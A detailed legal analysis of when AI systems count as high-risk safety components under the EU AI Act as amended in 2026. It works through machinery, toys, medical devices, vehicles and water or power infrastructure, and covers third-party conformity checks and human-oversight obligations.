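A mobile robot might carry shelves weighing several hundred kilograms through aisles where people also pick orders. A trained model uses data from the robot's cameras to choose its path and speed.

The model is an AI system because it infers its outputs from data, and it is a component of the robot, which is machinery. Machinery law is still in Annex I, although the 2026 amendment moved it to Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), "only Article 6(1)" and a few other provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and the new Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) are not among them. These two very probably still apply to the robot, because Article 2(2) concerns systems already classified as high-risk, while Article 6(1a) applies expressly to the classification in Article 6(1). The robot's classification still matters because the Commission must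 write requirements into machinery law for AI that Article 6(1) classes as high-risk.

The next consideration is the provider's stated purpose. If the provider advertises that the model "detects workers and keeps them safe", the model has a safety function and is a safety component, even if the robot also has good brakes. If every document instead describes the model as finding the quickest route to a shelf, it has no safety function, and the provider can try to rely on the exclusion for efficiency and automation.

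The exclusion fails if the model's errors would endanger someone, so the maker has to go through the ways it can go wrong:

- **Missed detection:** the model takes a crouching worker for a box and drives on.
- **False alarm:** it sees an obstacle that isn't there and brakes so hard that the shelf tips over.
- **Late output:** at two metres a second, a delay of half a second carries the robot another metre before it reacts.
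- **Drift:** the warehouse changes its layout and lighting, and the model gradually gets worse at judging distances.
- **Loss of function:** the robot stops dead in front of a fire exit.

The first two can injure a person directly, and both are realistic risks in a busy aisle. If the model controls the wheels with no other safeguard in between, it is a safety component under the failure part of the definition, regardless of how it is labelled in the documents.

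Many makers would argue that their AI is not a safety component because something else prevents harm when it fails. For example, a robot might have a separate laser scanner, with no AI in it, that cuts power to the wheels when anything comes too close. A navigation error then normally stops the robot and delays an order. This argument has some support, because the Commission assesses failure in the context of the product, and its treatment of the gas appliance also depends on the product's design. But none of the Commission's examples describes this kind of backup, so an authority could still reject the argument.

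The maker's argument is strong only if the scanner can stop the loaded robot safely from any speed it can reach, regardless of what the model does. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor will not detect a person leaning into the path of an overhanging shelf. A sudden stop won't keep the shelf from tipping and may even tip it. If the model sets the speed, it can send the robot into an aisle too fast for the scanner to stop it in time. The maker may also have let the model shrink the scanner's protective zone so that the robot can fit through narrow gaps, in which case a bad output disables the protection that the argument relies on.

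This may let makers keep a system outside the definition by adding safeguards, which seems acceptable up to a point. An effective independent scanner makes the robot safer, unlike a supervisor who presses a confirm button without looking, and the scanner itself remains subject to machinery law. But the maker needs to test the robot and scanner together, and to repeat the analysis when it changes the software. An update that raises the top speed from one metre a second to two could turn a navigation model that was outside the definition into a safety component.

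The loss-of-function case is harder because the danger can be indirect. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit endangers people only if there is a fire. Article 6(1b) covers any failure that "would endanger" people and does not require the danger to be direct, but the Commission's list of functions that are not safety functions includes product optimisation where failure would not "directly" lead to risks. A blocked exit is probably a minor concern in a warehouse with several wide exits, but where the only exit is at the end of an aisle, the maker would do better to treat blocking it as a real hazard.

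### Did the 2026 wording narrow the class or clarify it?

Commentators disagree about what the amendment did. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expected a narrower definition that could reduce the number of high-risk systems. The law firm was working from press releases about the political deal, not the final text. One of those, a European Parliament press release of 7 May, referred to "narrowing down" what qualifies as a safety component. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks regulation, also uses "narrowing" in the title of its entry, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

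*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written by another law firm, DLA Piper, after the Council's final approval, presents the change as a clarification. According to the paper, the old text left companies unsure when a performance feature became a safety component, and the new text is more precise. It contrasts AI that optimises a factory's energy use, where a failure may only waste energy, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down.

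Recital 7 supports both sides. In it, the European Union says the old definition was unclear and risked making the high-risk class too wide. The second criticism makes sense only if the legislators expected that some systems would no longer be classed as high-risk.

How many AI systems stop counting as safety components depends on how one read the old text. The amendment rules out the broad reading, under which any AI that helped run a dangerous machine had a "safety function". It changes little, apart from the property cases, for anyone who already tied safety functions to the provider's purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines take this narrower view, quoting the old definition but interpreting it almost exactly as the new one reads. This doesn't prove that the amendment only clarified the law, because the Commission published the draft twelve days after the political deal and may well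 have written its interpretation to match.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 left the definition of a safety component unchanged. In March 2026, two committees of the European Parliament (2026) proposed that a component should count only if its functioning was necessary for the product to comply with EU safety requirements. Under that test, the maker of the warehouse robot could have argued that the robot's scanner alone ensured compliance and that the navigation model was irrelevant. The committees also wanted to exclude automation and similar functions if their failure would not "directly create risks to health or safety". The final articles include neither the compliance test nor the word "directly", so for machines that can injure people, the final text is considerably wider than the committees wanted.

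Civil society groups still see a loophole. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, accepts that the safeguard for dangerous failures is "important" but objects that providers can present systems that affect workers as optimisation or efficiency tools, even when a system's failure has serious consequences. It also argues that moving machinery to Section B makes the problem worse, because the two changes together make it easier for industrial AI to avoid the Act's high-risk route.

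Where the danger is physical, the wording of Article 6(1b) answers the first worry fairly well, since a label such as "route optimisation" does not change what happens when a loaded robot hits someone. It helps less in practice, because the provider also writes the first analysis of how its system can fail, and a provider that sees its model as an efficiency tool may not look very hard for ways it could hurt people. EDRi's point is stronger for harms that occur without any failure. Software that sets the pace for warehouse pickers can exhaust them while working as intended, and neither part of the definition clearly covers that.

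Authorities are unlikely to settle these disputes soon. The new paragraphs of Article 6 apply only from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert.

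## Which machines need an outside safety check, and how does that settle the class?

A safety component makes a product high-risk only if product law also requires an independent body to check that product before sale. Article 6(1)(b) applies this condition to the product that contains the AI system, or to the AI system itself if a company sells it as a separate product. This condition settles the classification of most robots. The AI that controls where a driverless sprayer releases chemicals may well be a safety component, but the sprayer can still fall outside the high-risk class if the law lets its maker do the whole safety check alone.

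### How makers show that a product is safe

Before selling a product that EU safety law covers, the maker must show that the product meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. EU product laws build this process from a shared set of procedures, or modules, labelled A to H, which the European Commission describes in its draft guidelines.

Under module A, the maker tests the product, compiles the technical file and signs the declaration of conformity without any outsider. Two variants, A1 and A2, add checks during production by a notified body or by an accredited in-house body. The stricter procedures always involve a notified body, and machinery makers can choose from three of them:

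- **Type examination (module B):** the notified body examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every machine it produces matches (module C).
- **Full quality assurance (module H):** the notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system.
- **Unit verification (module G):** the notified body examines one particular machine, which suits custom-built equipment.

According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, module A is meant for simple products that pose a low risk to the public. Legislators choose stricter modules for riskier products, so the AI Act in effect reuses existing risk ratings. Many of those ratings are based on hazards like blades, crushing and falls, not software.

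The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the older machinery directive on 20 January 2027, sorts machines into three groups. Two are listed in its own Annex I, which is unrelated to Annex I of the AI Act. Part A lists six categories whose makers must use a notified body. Part B lists nineteen categories whose makers may use module A if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body too. Makers of all other machinery use module A. Neither list names industrial robots, warehouse vehicles or crop sprayers.

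### Does "required" include a check that the maker can avoid?

Suppose two companies make the same ride-on toy car, with an AI brake that stops it before it hits something. One follows the harmonised standards for toys and signs its own declaration, while the other departs from them and has to use a notified body. Article 6(1)(b) covers a product that "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment", and it isn't obvious that this describes the first company's car.

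The European Commission says that both cars are high-risk. It reasons that a product already faces enhanced scrutiny if the law allows self-assessment only under harmonised standards, and that the maker cannot change the risk class by choosing a different procedure. It relies on Recital 15 of the new toy safety regulation, which says that a maker's decision to opt out of an outside check "should not affect the classification" of an AI toy. The Commission applies the same reasoning to machinery, so it counts products on both the optional and the compulsory list.

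There are good objections to this reading. In ordinary English, a step that someone may lawfully skip is not required. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the machinery law, describes outside assessment as compulsory only for the six categories in Part A. The Commission also has to extend the condition to "equivalent mechanisms", a phrase that does not appear in Article 6(1). Its best quotation comes from a recital in a law about toys, which is weak authority for classifying machinery.

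The Commission's reading has stronger support in the AI Act itself. Some product laws let manufacturers self-assess if they follow harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, makers of high-risk products may use that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the option to self-assess took a product out of the high-risk class, this rule would apply to almost nothing.

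Recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus on AI supports the same reading. It separates the class of a product from the procedure its maker chooses, and it confirms that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically have to go to a notified body. This reading is awkward because a product can be "required to undergo" a check that it never undergoes. But the narrow reading is worse, because a toy would be high-risk while the relevant standards were missing and would stop being high-risk when they appeared, although the toy itself had not changed.

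The Commission therefore has the better argument, at least for products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as toys. The answer is a little less certain for machinery, because Recital 20 and Article 43(3) refer only to Section A, and the legislators moved machinery to Section B after the Commission published its draft. A chainsaw maker could argue that the legislators confirmed the broad reading for toys but left the question open for machinery. However, Article 6(1) uses the same words for both sections, and a court would need a good reason to give "required" two meanings in one sentence.

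The dispute matters less for now because the option to self-assess is hard to use. Most of the standards for high-risk AI are still missing, as European Parliament Research reports, so a toy maker cannot yet follow standards covering all the Act's requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes that harmonised standards under the machinery regulation do not yet address AI either. Until they do, a maker of a listed machine with an AI safety component will probably need a notified body, and if so, an outside check is required on either reading. The dispute will become important if the standards arrive before the product rules start to apply on 2 August 2028.

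Makers who need a notified body may find few ready. Under the amended Article 43(3), bodies that already check Section A products can also assess compliance with the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Checks that have nothing to do with safety

Some products need an outside check for reasons unrelated to injury. A device with Wi-Fi falls under the EU's radio equipment law, which protects the radio spectrum as well as people. The European Commission notes that a maker can always use module A for the safety of radio equipment, even without harmonised standards. For some other aspects, makers can use module A only if they follow the standards, so a company with an unusual antenna design might have to use a notified body.

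Without a special rule, that antenna could make the device's AI high-risk. The European Union prevented this with Article 6(1c), one of three paragraphs it added to Article 6 in 2026. If a product needs an outside check "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety", the check does not count towards high-risk status. The paragraph gives radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples, but only where they do not affect health and safety. A check for interference that could stop a pacemaker would therefore still count, while a check for interference that only disturbs a neighbour's television would not.

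In its draft, the Commission had already tried to reach a similar result by reading "safety component" as excluding interests such as radio spectrum. Article 6(1c) is a firmer basis because it is binding and addresses the outside check directly.

The machinery regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws. A home robot vacuum with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment, so it is excluded, and its maker can assess its safety alone. Even if the software could cause the vacuum to trip someone on the stairs, the product would not meet the outside-check condition. A larger model for supermarkets is not a domestic appliance, so the machinery regulation applies to it.

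### Machinery law reacts to learning

The compulsory list in the machinery regulation has two entries about AI. One covers safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and are responsible for "ensuring safety functions". The other covers machines with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems". If a robot's built-in person detector keeps learning, the maker needs a notified body to assess the detector but not the gearbox.

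These entries come closer to an autonomy test than anything in Article 6 of the AI Act, but their criterion is learning combined with a protective task. Elsewhere, the regulation pairs self-evolving behaviour with machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the list omits that phrase. The list covers a camera that keeps learning to recognise fingers near a saw blade, even if a worker feeds in every plank by hand, but not a forklift that drives itself on a fixed program.

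Under Article 6(7) of the machinery regulation, a category belongs on the compulsory list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards, a record of similar serious accidents, or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Learning safety systems get the strictest treatment because they fit the first and last of these conditions well. They might move to the optional list once engineers have agreed standards and reliable ways of testing them.

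For some machines, more automation means less scrutiny, the opposite of what a general autonomy test would produce. Metal presses and plastics-moulding machines are on the optional list only if a person loads or unloads them by hand, so a press that a robot arm feeds instead is not on it. This makes sense as injury prevention, because a worker who loads a press puts their hands where it closes.

The phrase "ensuring safety functions" has a larger effect on autonomous machines because it limits the two AI entries in the machinery regulation to systems whose purpose is to provide protection. Most AI that drives a machine is a safety component only because its failure would endanger people, so those entries don't cover it. They exclude the warehouse robot's route-finding model, even if it could seriously injure someone. Unless the robot is on one of the lists for another reason, its maker uses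 module A and the model is not high-risk.

The lists can produce classifications that are hard to defend as a ranking of danger. Portable chainsaws for woodworking are on the optional list. If a maker adds an AI system that stops the chain when the saw kicks back, that system is a safety component of a listed machine. On the Commission's reading it is high-risk, even though the person holding the saw controls everything else. A self-driving forklift can weigh two tonnes and share an aisle with pedestrians, yet it is on neither list. This difference arises because the AI Act relies on lists that regulators drew up largely for older hazards.

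The Commission can add, remove or move categories on the lists through delegated acts, which would change the high-risk class without an amendment to the AI Act. According to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2025), which advises the Commission on machinery law, member states had to submit accident data by 20 July 2025 and must do so every five years after that. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose amendments. It could therefore add mobile robots to a list, but only once the data showed a pattern of serious injuries, unless a member state raised its own concerns sooner.

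### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Most machine-learning systems in machines do not learn while in use. Developers train and test the model, freeze its parameters and install the same version in every unit. The law's treatment of a large share of AI safety systems depends on whether such a frozen model has "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define this term.

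Intertek argues that frozen models are covered because the risk comes from the adaptive nature of machine learning itself, so a system that adapted during training still counts after its maker has stopped it from learning. Intertek sells testing services and would gain from a wide reading, but the argument is somewhat persuasive. Engineers cannot list in advance how a neural network will respond to every image, whether or not it is still learning, and the compulsory list exists to address that kind of uncertainty. The word "partially" also suggests that the legislators were not thinking only of machines that learn constantly.

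The wording mostly favours reading "self-evolving" as behaviour that keeps changing after sale. Every machine-learning model adapts during training, so if training were enough, "self-evolving" would add nothing to the entries' separate mention of machine learning. The safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III also describe change after sale. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. Another requirement restricts changes to settings or rules that the machine generates, including during its "learning phase". These provisions fit a frozen model poorly, because it generates no new rules and has no learning phase after delivery.

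The narrow reading therefore seems to fit the text better, though a court could disagree based on the purpose of the list. The Commission has not settled the matter. Its guide to the machinery regulation exists only as draft chapters on parts of Annex III, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery compliance company.

Even on the narrow reading, whether a model counts as "frozen" depends on how it is updated. If engineers retrain a model each month, test it and release an update, its behaviour evolves, but not by itself. But if a fleet of robots pools its camera data and installs a retrained model overnight without anyone's approval, the behaviour is self-evolving in any natural sense, even though each robot runs a fixed model during the day. A maker who wants to rely on the narrow reading therefore needs to control its updates as well as the version it first sells.

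For a frozen system that detects people, the class may also depend on whether it is sold separately or built into a machine. "Protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" are on the optional list. The regulation defines a safety component as something a company places on the market independently, so this entry most naturally covers a detector that a robot maker buys from a supplier. The legislators added a separate entry for learning systems already built into a machine, but not for built-in frozen detectors. On the Commission's reading, a frozen detector sold as a separate device would be high-risk, but the same detector probably would not be if the robot maker built it into its own robot.

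This result is uncomfortable because the worker in front of the robot depends on the detector equally in both cases. The built-in version must still meet the ordinary safety requirements for machinery, but it would not have to meet the extra requirements for high-risk AI that are due to be added to machinery law by August 2028.

### Medical devices that measure and treat

Medical device law has a rule that depends more directly on what a machine does without a person. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 22 in Annex VIII puts an active device that gives treatment in class III if a built-in diagnostic function significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

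An automated insulin pump is a closed-loop system. It reads the patient's glucose from a sensor, calculates and delivers a dose, then uses the next reading to adjust. No doctor or nurse decides each dose. Rule 22 does not apply to a pump that delivers only the rate a nurse has entered, because a person has already interpreted the patient's condition. This difference between the two pumps is close to what people usually mean by autonomy.

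However, this difference rarely changes the outcome under the AI Act. Devices in classes IIa and IIb also need a check by a notified body, and a pump that delivers potentially dangerous drugs is normally in class IIb even if a nurse sets the rate. AI that controls either pump is therefore likely to be high-risk. Class III devices face stricter scrutiny under medical device law, but the AI Act's test is only whether an outside check is required.

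For the AI Act, the important boundary is between class I and the higher classes. Makers of most class I devices assess them without a notified body. Powered wheelchairs are usually in class I, so AI that steers one through a crowded street could be a safety component and still not be high-risk, even though it moves a vulnerable person among traffic. The closed-loop rule would not move the wheelchair into a higher class, because the AI does not diagnose anything.

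### Five machines

On the Commission's reading, toy law always satisfies the condition of an outside safety check, so a toy's classification depends on whether its AI is a safety component. The Commission says that AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component. AI that steers a heavy ride-on car probably is, since a wrong turn could take a child into a pond. A palm-sized robot that rolls across the floor is unlikely to hurt anyone unless its motors can trap a finger.

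Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a national authority has to approve each type of road vehicle before sale, so road vehicles do not use modules A to H. The Commission explains the outside-check condition mainly through those modules, but it lists lane assistance as an example of a safety component and treats vehicle law as part of the product-safety route. The authority's approval is independent of the maker, so it very probably counts as an outside check.

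Some driverless shuttles are too slow to count as motor vehicles under Regulation 2018/858, which defines a motor vehicle as one designed to exceed 25 kilometres per hour. The machinery regulation excludes only vehicles that fall within vehicle law, so these shuttles may be machinery. Their class would then depend on the same questions about learning and built-in detectors as a factory robot's, even though they carry passengers on public streets.

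The table's classifications apply only to machines whose software meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Insulin pump software that follows a fixed formula written by engineers might not meet it.

| Machine | Is the AI a safety component? | Does product law require an outside check? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative robot with AI human detection | Yes. The detection system's purpose is to prevent injury. | Yes, if the detector keeps learning. If it is frozen, yes for a separately sold detector on the Commission's reading, but probably not for one the robot maker builds in. | Depends on whether the detector learns after sale and how the maker sells it. |
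| Robot vacuum cleaner for the home | Usually not, because a light, slow machine is unlikely to injure anyone. | No. The maker can assess safety alone, and a check of the radio does not count. | No. |
| Automated insulin pump | Yes. A wrong dose can kill the patient. | Yes. It is a class III medical device. | Yes. |
| AI toy that moves | Depends on its weight and speed, and on what the AI controls. | Yes on the Commission's reading, even if the maker self-assesses under harmonised standards. | Yes, if a failure could hurt a child. Otherwise no. |
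| Driverless shuttle | Yes. A driving error could injure passengers or pedestrians. | Very probably, if it is designed to exceed 25 km/h, because it needs type-approval. A slower shuttle may fall under machinery law. | Very probably for the faster shuttle. For the slower one, it depends on the same points as for the robot. |

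## When is AI that runs roads, water, gas or electricity high-risk?

Only the product-safety route depends on an outside safety check. Software that controls a town's water mains may run on the water company's own servers and never form part of a product that needs such a check. The Act covers this software through Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Point 2 of the annex lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure (such as data centres), road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

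ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that AI failures in such infrastructure could put life and health at risk "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic life. It describes safety components as systems that "directly protect" the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description because it protects the servers but they can run without it.

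### Three conditions

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission announces two conditions for this use and then adds a third. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counts all three as cumulative:

1. The provider intends the system to be a safety component.
2. The provider intends it for the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
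3. The organisation that uses it is a "critical entity", which means that a member state has identified it as one under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running.

Under the second condition, water includes waste water, and gas includes storage sites and liquefied gas terminals, but the Commission leaves out oil and hydrogen. It also leaves out safety components in nuclear energy production, because other treaties and laws cover them, though AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still be high-risk.

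Under the third condition, a pressure controller could be high-risk at a big city's water company but not at a village supplier that no member state has identified. That fits the recital's focus on large-scale harm. The condition has less support in the text of the Act, which borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure. As the Commission paraphrases it, the definition covers any asset, network or system "necessary for the provision of" an essential service. This describes the infrastructure rather than its operator, so a court could decide that the third condition is too narrow.

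The condition is also hard for providers to apply, because they may not know which of their customers are critical entities. The European Commission says that a provider can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a critical entity can require compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status. A provider that sells to water companies in general is safer assuming that some of them are critical entities.

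The rules for these systems start on 2 December 2027, but many older systems will be exempt. McCann FitzGerald notes that a system already in use by then stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus explain that the exemption applies to a type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Control equipment in a waterworks can stay in place for decades, so the exemption could matter more for infrastructure than for most software.

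### What "safety component" means for a network

The general definition of a safety component has two parts, covering protective purpose and dangerous failures. For infrastructure, the European Commission relies almost entirely on the first, asking whether the AI system itself directly protects the physical integrity of the network. A system can do this by watching for dangerous conditions, detecting maintenance that the network needs to stay safe, preventing or limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise don't count as safety components. The Commission also says to consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm.

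The best way to reconcile the draft's examples is to ask whether a network can run safely without the AI, not just whether it can run. The Commission treats the fact that a network can run without the AI as a reason both to include a system and to exclude one. It calls a system that spots overweight objects on weak bridges a safety component, and adds that managing the bridges does not require it. The bridge can open to traffic without this system, but if overloaded it might collapse with people on it. The Commission excludes a traffic analysis platform partly because traffic systems "can function without it". If that platform fails, traffic just flows less smoothly.

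The July 2026 amendment creates a bigger problem for the draft's approach. Article 6(1a), the exclusion for efficiency and automation, is not confined to products, because it begins "For the purposes of this Regulation". Article 6(1b) is not confined to products either. It overrides the exclusion if a failure would endanger people, whether or not the system's purpose is protective. Under the amended Article 113, both paragraphs apply to Annex III systems eight months earlier than to products.

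A provider might sell software that doses chlorine into drinking water purely as a way to save chemicals. The draft's approach would seem to treat it as optimisation, but under Article 6(1b) it is a safety component if an overdose would make people ill. Recital 55 seems to exclude software that the waterworks needs in order to function. However, a recital cannot override an article, and it would be strange if AI stopped counting as a safety component because the waterworks depended on it more. The Commission will need to revise this part of the draft, or at least explain how it fits the new text.

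**Cybersecurity.** The European Commission also relies on Recital 55 to exclude components used "solely" for cybersecurity. Its examples include decoy systems that attract attackers and software that monitors a power grid's communication network for intrusions and alerts security staff. The grid software works separately from the equipment that controls the grid. If the same product also opened circuit breakers when it detected an attack, it would no longer serve cybersecurity alone, and its provider would have to assess the physical function.

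One objection to the exclusion is that an intruder who takes over a valve can flood a street, just as a faulty controller can. The draft partly addresses this by also excluding components that only prevent damage caused by third parties. But it lists cameras, radar and drone control around electricity sites as high-risk, although their main job is presumably to keep third parties out. The Commission seems to distinguish physical from digital protection without saying so explicitly. Article 6(1b) also contains no exception for cybersecurity. A provider could argue that a failed intrusion detector endangers nobody until someone attacks. That is probably right, but no court has considered it.

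### A controller, a recommendation and a forecast

Suppose a water company that counts as a critical entity uses three AI tools on the same drinking-water mains. The first reads the pressure sensors and adjusts the valves by itself. The second runs the same model on the same readings but shows the proposed setting to an operator, who accepts or rejects it. The third predicts how much water the town will use tomorrow.

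An AI controller for water pressure is high-risk if its provider sells it to keep the pressure within safe limits. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let dirty groundwater in through cracks. If the provider sells it only to reduce pumping costs, whether it is high-risk depends on Article 6(1b) and on the backups. A mechanical relief valve may prevent a burst but does nothing about low pressure, so the provider would need a second safeguard before it could argue that a failure endangers nobody.

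The recommending tool is harder to classify. The Commission's general position is that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, and this tool has the same purpose as the controller. Several of the Commission's examples also support treating them alike. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk, lists as high-risk an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system, a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, and even a translation tool for transport control rooms. None of these systems operates equipment. If a sensor that only reports pressure is high-risk, a tool that also recommends a response almost certainly is too.

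On the same page, the European Commission gives other examples that it says are not high-risk. One is software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads. The Commission excludes it partly because it "does not act on itself" and only gives the operator more options. Another is a robot that patrols a heating plant on its own, which is excluded because it can only detect problems, not intervene. Yet the draft lists detecting dangerous situations as the first of six safety functions, and the pressure sensor also only detects them.

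The Commission's reasoning about the grid tool is also incomplete. It observes that a false warning causes no outage but does not discuss a missed warning, although it counts missed detections as failures elsewhere in the draft. An operator who has learned to rely on the tool may do nothing when it gives no warning.

The more convincing reason in the grid example is that the software is one precaution among several and the grid does not depend on it for safety. By the same reasoning, the operator's other sources of information in a water system matter more than the operator's power to decide. A tool that recommends changes may fall outside the high-risk class if independent alarms would report dangerous pressure anyway. If the control room relies on the tool to learn of the danger, the tool is high-risk, even though a person approves every change. This reasoning could also exclude a fully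 automatic controller with good enough backups, so adding a person to approve decisions does not by itself help a provider avoid the high-risk class.

If the provider sells the tool only to save energy, the operator's check could still matter indirectly, like a nurse's confirmation of an infusion pump's flow rate. An experienced operator with a separate pressure gauge would reject many bad settings that an automatic controller would apply.

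The demand forecast is very probably not high-risk. The Commission excludes the equivalent tool for electricity because other systems handle the core safety functions. It even excludes forecasts of grid imbalances that could affect the stability of the grid, because it sees no direct link to harm. Article 6(1b) does not require a direct link, so that exclusion is less secure than it was in May. If a water forecast were poor, the company would normally have hours to notice and pump more.

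### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system that meets all the conditions for an Annex III use can still avoid the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. *Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems*, which reproduces the amended Article 6, lists four conditions, any one of which is enough:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting files or detecting duplicates.
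2. It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that matters to a listed use.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they allow exceptions to protective rules. But it does not add a separate test of risk, so a system that meets one condition may be exempt even if some risk remains. The exception does not apply under the product-safety route.

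The exception is also unavailable if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour. This will seldom affect a pressure controller, but it could affect software that compares the valve settings chosen on different shifts. If the software only looks for unusual settings, it might meet the third condition. If it also rates each operator's reliability, it profiles them and the exception no longer applies.

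The recommending tool meets none of the four conditions. Choosing a pressure requires judging what is safe, so the task is not merely procedural. The operator has not finished any work for the tool to improve, and the tool deals with the current pressure, not with past decisions. The tool also fails the fourth condition, even though the operator makes the final decision, because the Commission accepts only general input as preparatory, such as background information for the operator. In its view, a system that produces a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role".

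The operator's freedom to refuse therefore does not help the provider. A provider could make the tool do less, for example by limiting it to fetching the last year's readings and the valve's manual. That version might be preparatory, but it probably wouldn't be a safety component anyway. McCann FitzGerald says more generally that the exception will be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than the four conditions allow.

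Article 6(3) is the only classification rule that expressly gives weight to a human assessment, but a person's role can also affect whether a system counts as a safety component. In practice, the definition of a safety component may matter more, because the Commission excluded the grid warning tool partly on the ground that it leaves the action to an operator. If the final guidelines keep that example, providers of advisory tools will have a better argument under the definition than under the Article 6(3) exception.

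They will also have less paperwork. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before sale and register the system in a public EU database. The European Commission expects the provider to state in that document the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The European Union kept both duties in July 2026, although it cut two items from the information that providers must register. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

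These duties apply to systems "referred to in Annex III". A provider that decides its tool is not a safety component places the tool outside the annex, so Article 6(4) does not require the provider to write down its reasons or register the tool. An authority that wanted to check this decision would first have to find out that the tool existed.

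## Which oversight rules apply to robots, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices?

An AI system can be high-risk and still fall outside Article 14, which requires a design that lets people monitor, understand, override and stop the system. An insulin pump, a factory robot and a driverless bus may all contain high-risk AI, but only the pump's maker will have to comply with Article 14 itself. The robot's maker has to follow machinery law, which gives a human supervisor a narrower role, and the bus's maker has to follow vehicle law, which may not require a supervisor.

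### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contains nine, which cover products including cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment, drones and, since July 2026, machinery. AI in a product covered by either section can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the consequences depend on the section.

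For Section A products, Articles 8 to 15 apply directly from 2 August 2028. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) applies only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers' duties and Article 99 on fines therefore do not apply directly. Most of Articles 102 to 112 amend other product laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

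Read literally, Article 2(2) puts a robot with high-risk AI under fewer of the Act's rules than a robot whose AI is not high-risk, because it removes the other articles only for systems that Article 6(1) classes as high-risk. A company that uses a robot whose AI is not high-risk must still support its staff's AI literacy under Article 4, but that duty seems not to apply if the AI is high-risk. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and a court might look for an interpretation that avoids it.

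Article 2(2) does not mention systems that are high-risk under Annex III. For example, an AI system might control a water company's pumps to keep the mains at a safe pressure. If machinery law requires no outside check of the pumps, the system is high-risk only as a safety component in the water supply, and Article 14 applies in full from 2 December 2027. If it does require one, the system is high-risk on both grounds, and the Act does not specify which set of rules prevails. Article 14 should probably still apply, since it would make little sense to remove that protection from more dangerous pumps.

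Article 60a is the only provision in the Act that applies human oversight directly to Section B products, and it covers only tests. It lets member states allow makers to test vehicles or machines in real conditions before they go on sale. Through a reference to the Act's general rules on such tests, it requires oversight by qualified people with the necessary training and authority. The reference leaves out the condition that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions, which would be hard to meet once a vehicle has acted on a decision, such as a lorry changing lanes.

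### How machinery ended up in Section B

The Commission's original proposal does not seem to have included the move. The May compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mentions only the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation in its title. The machinery amendments are in an inserted "Article 2a", so the negotiators probably added them later.

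According to MedTech Europe, a trade body for medical technology companies, Parliament supported moving the AI requirements entirely into the sectors' own laws, while the Council wanted medical devices to stay under both sets of rules. The negotiators' deal of 6 May kept medical devices in Section A and moved only machinery.

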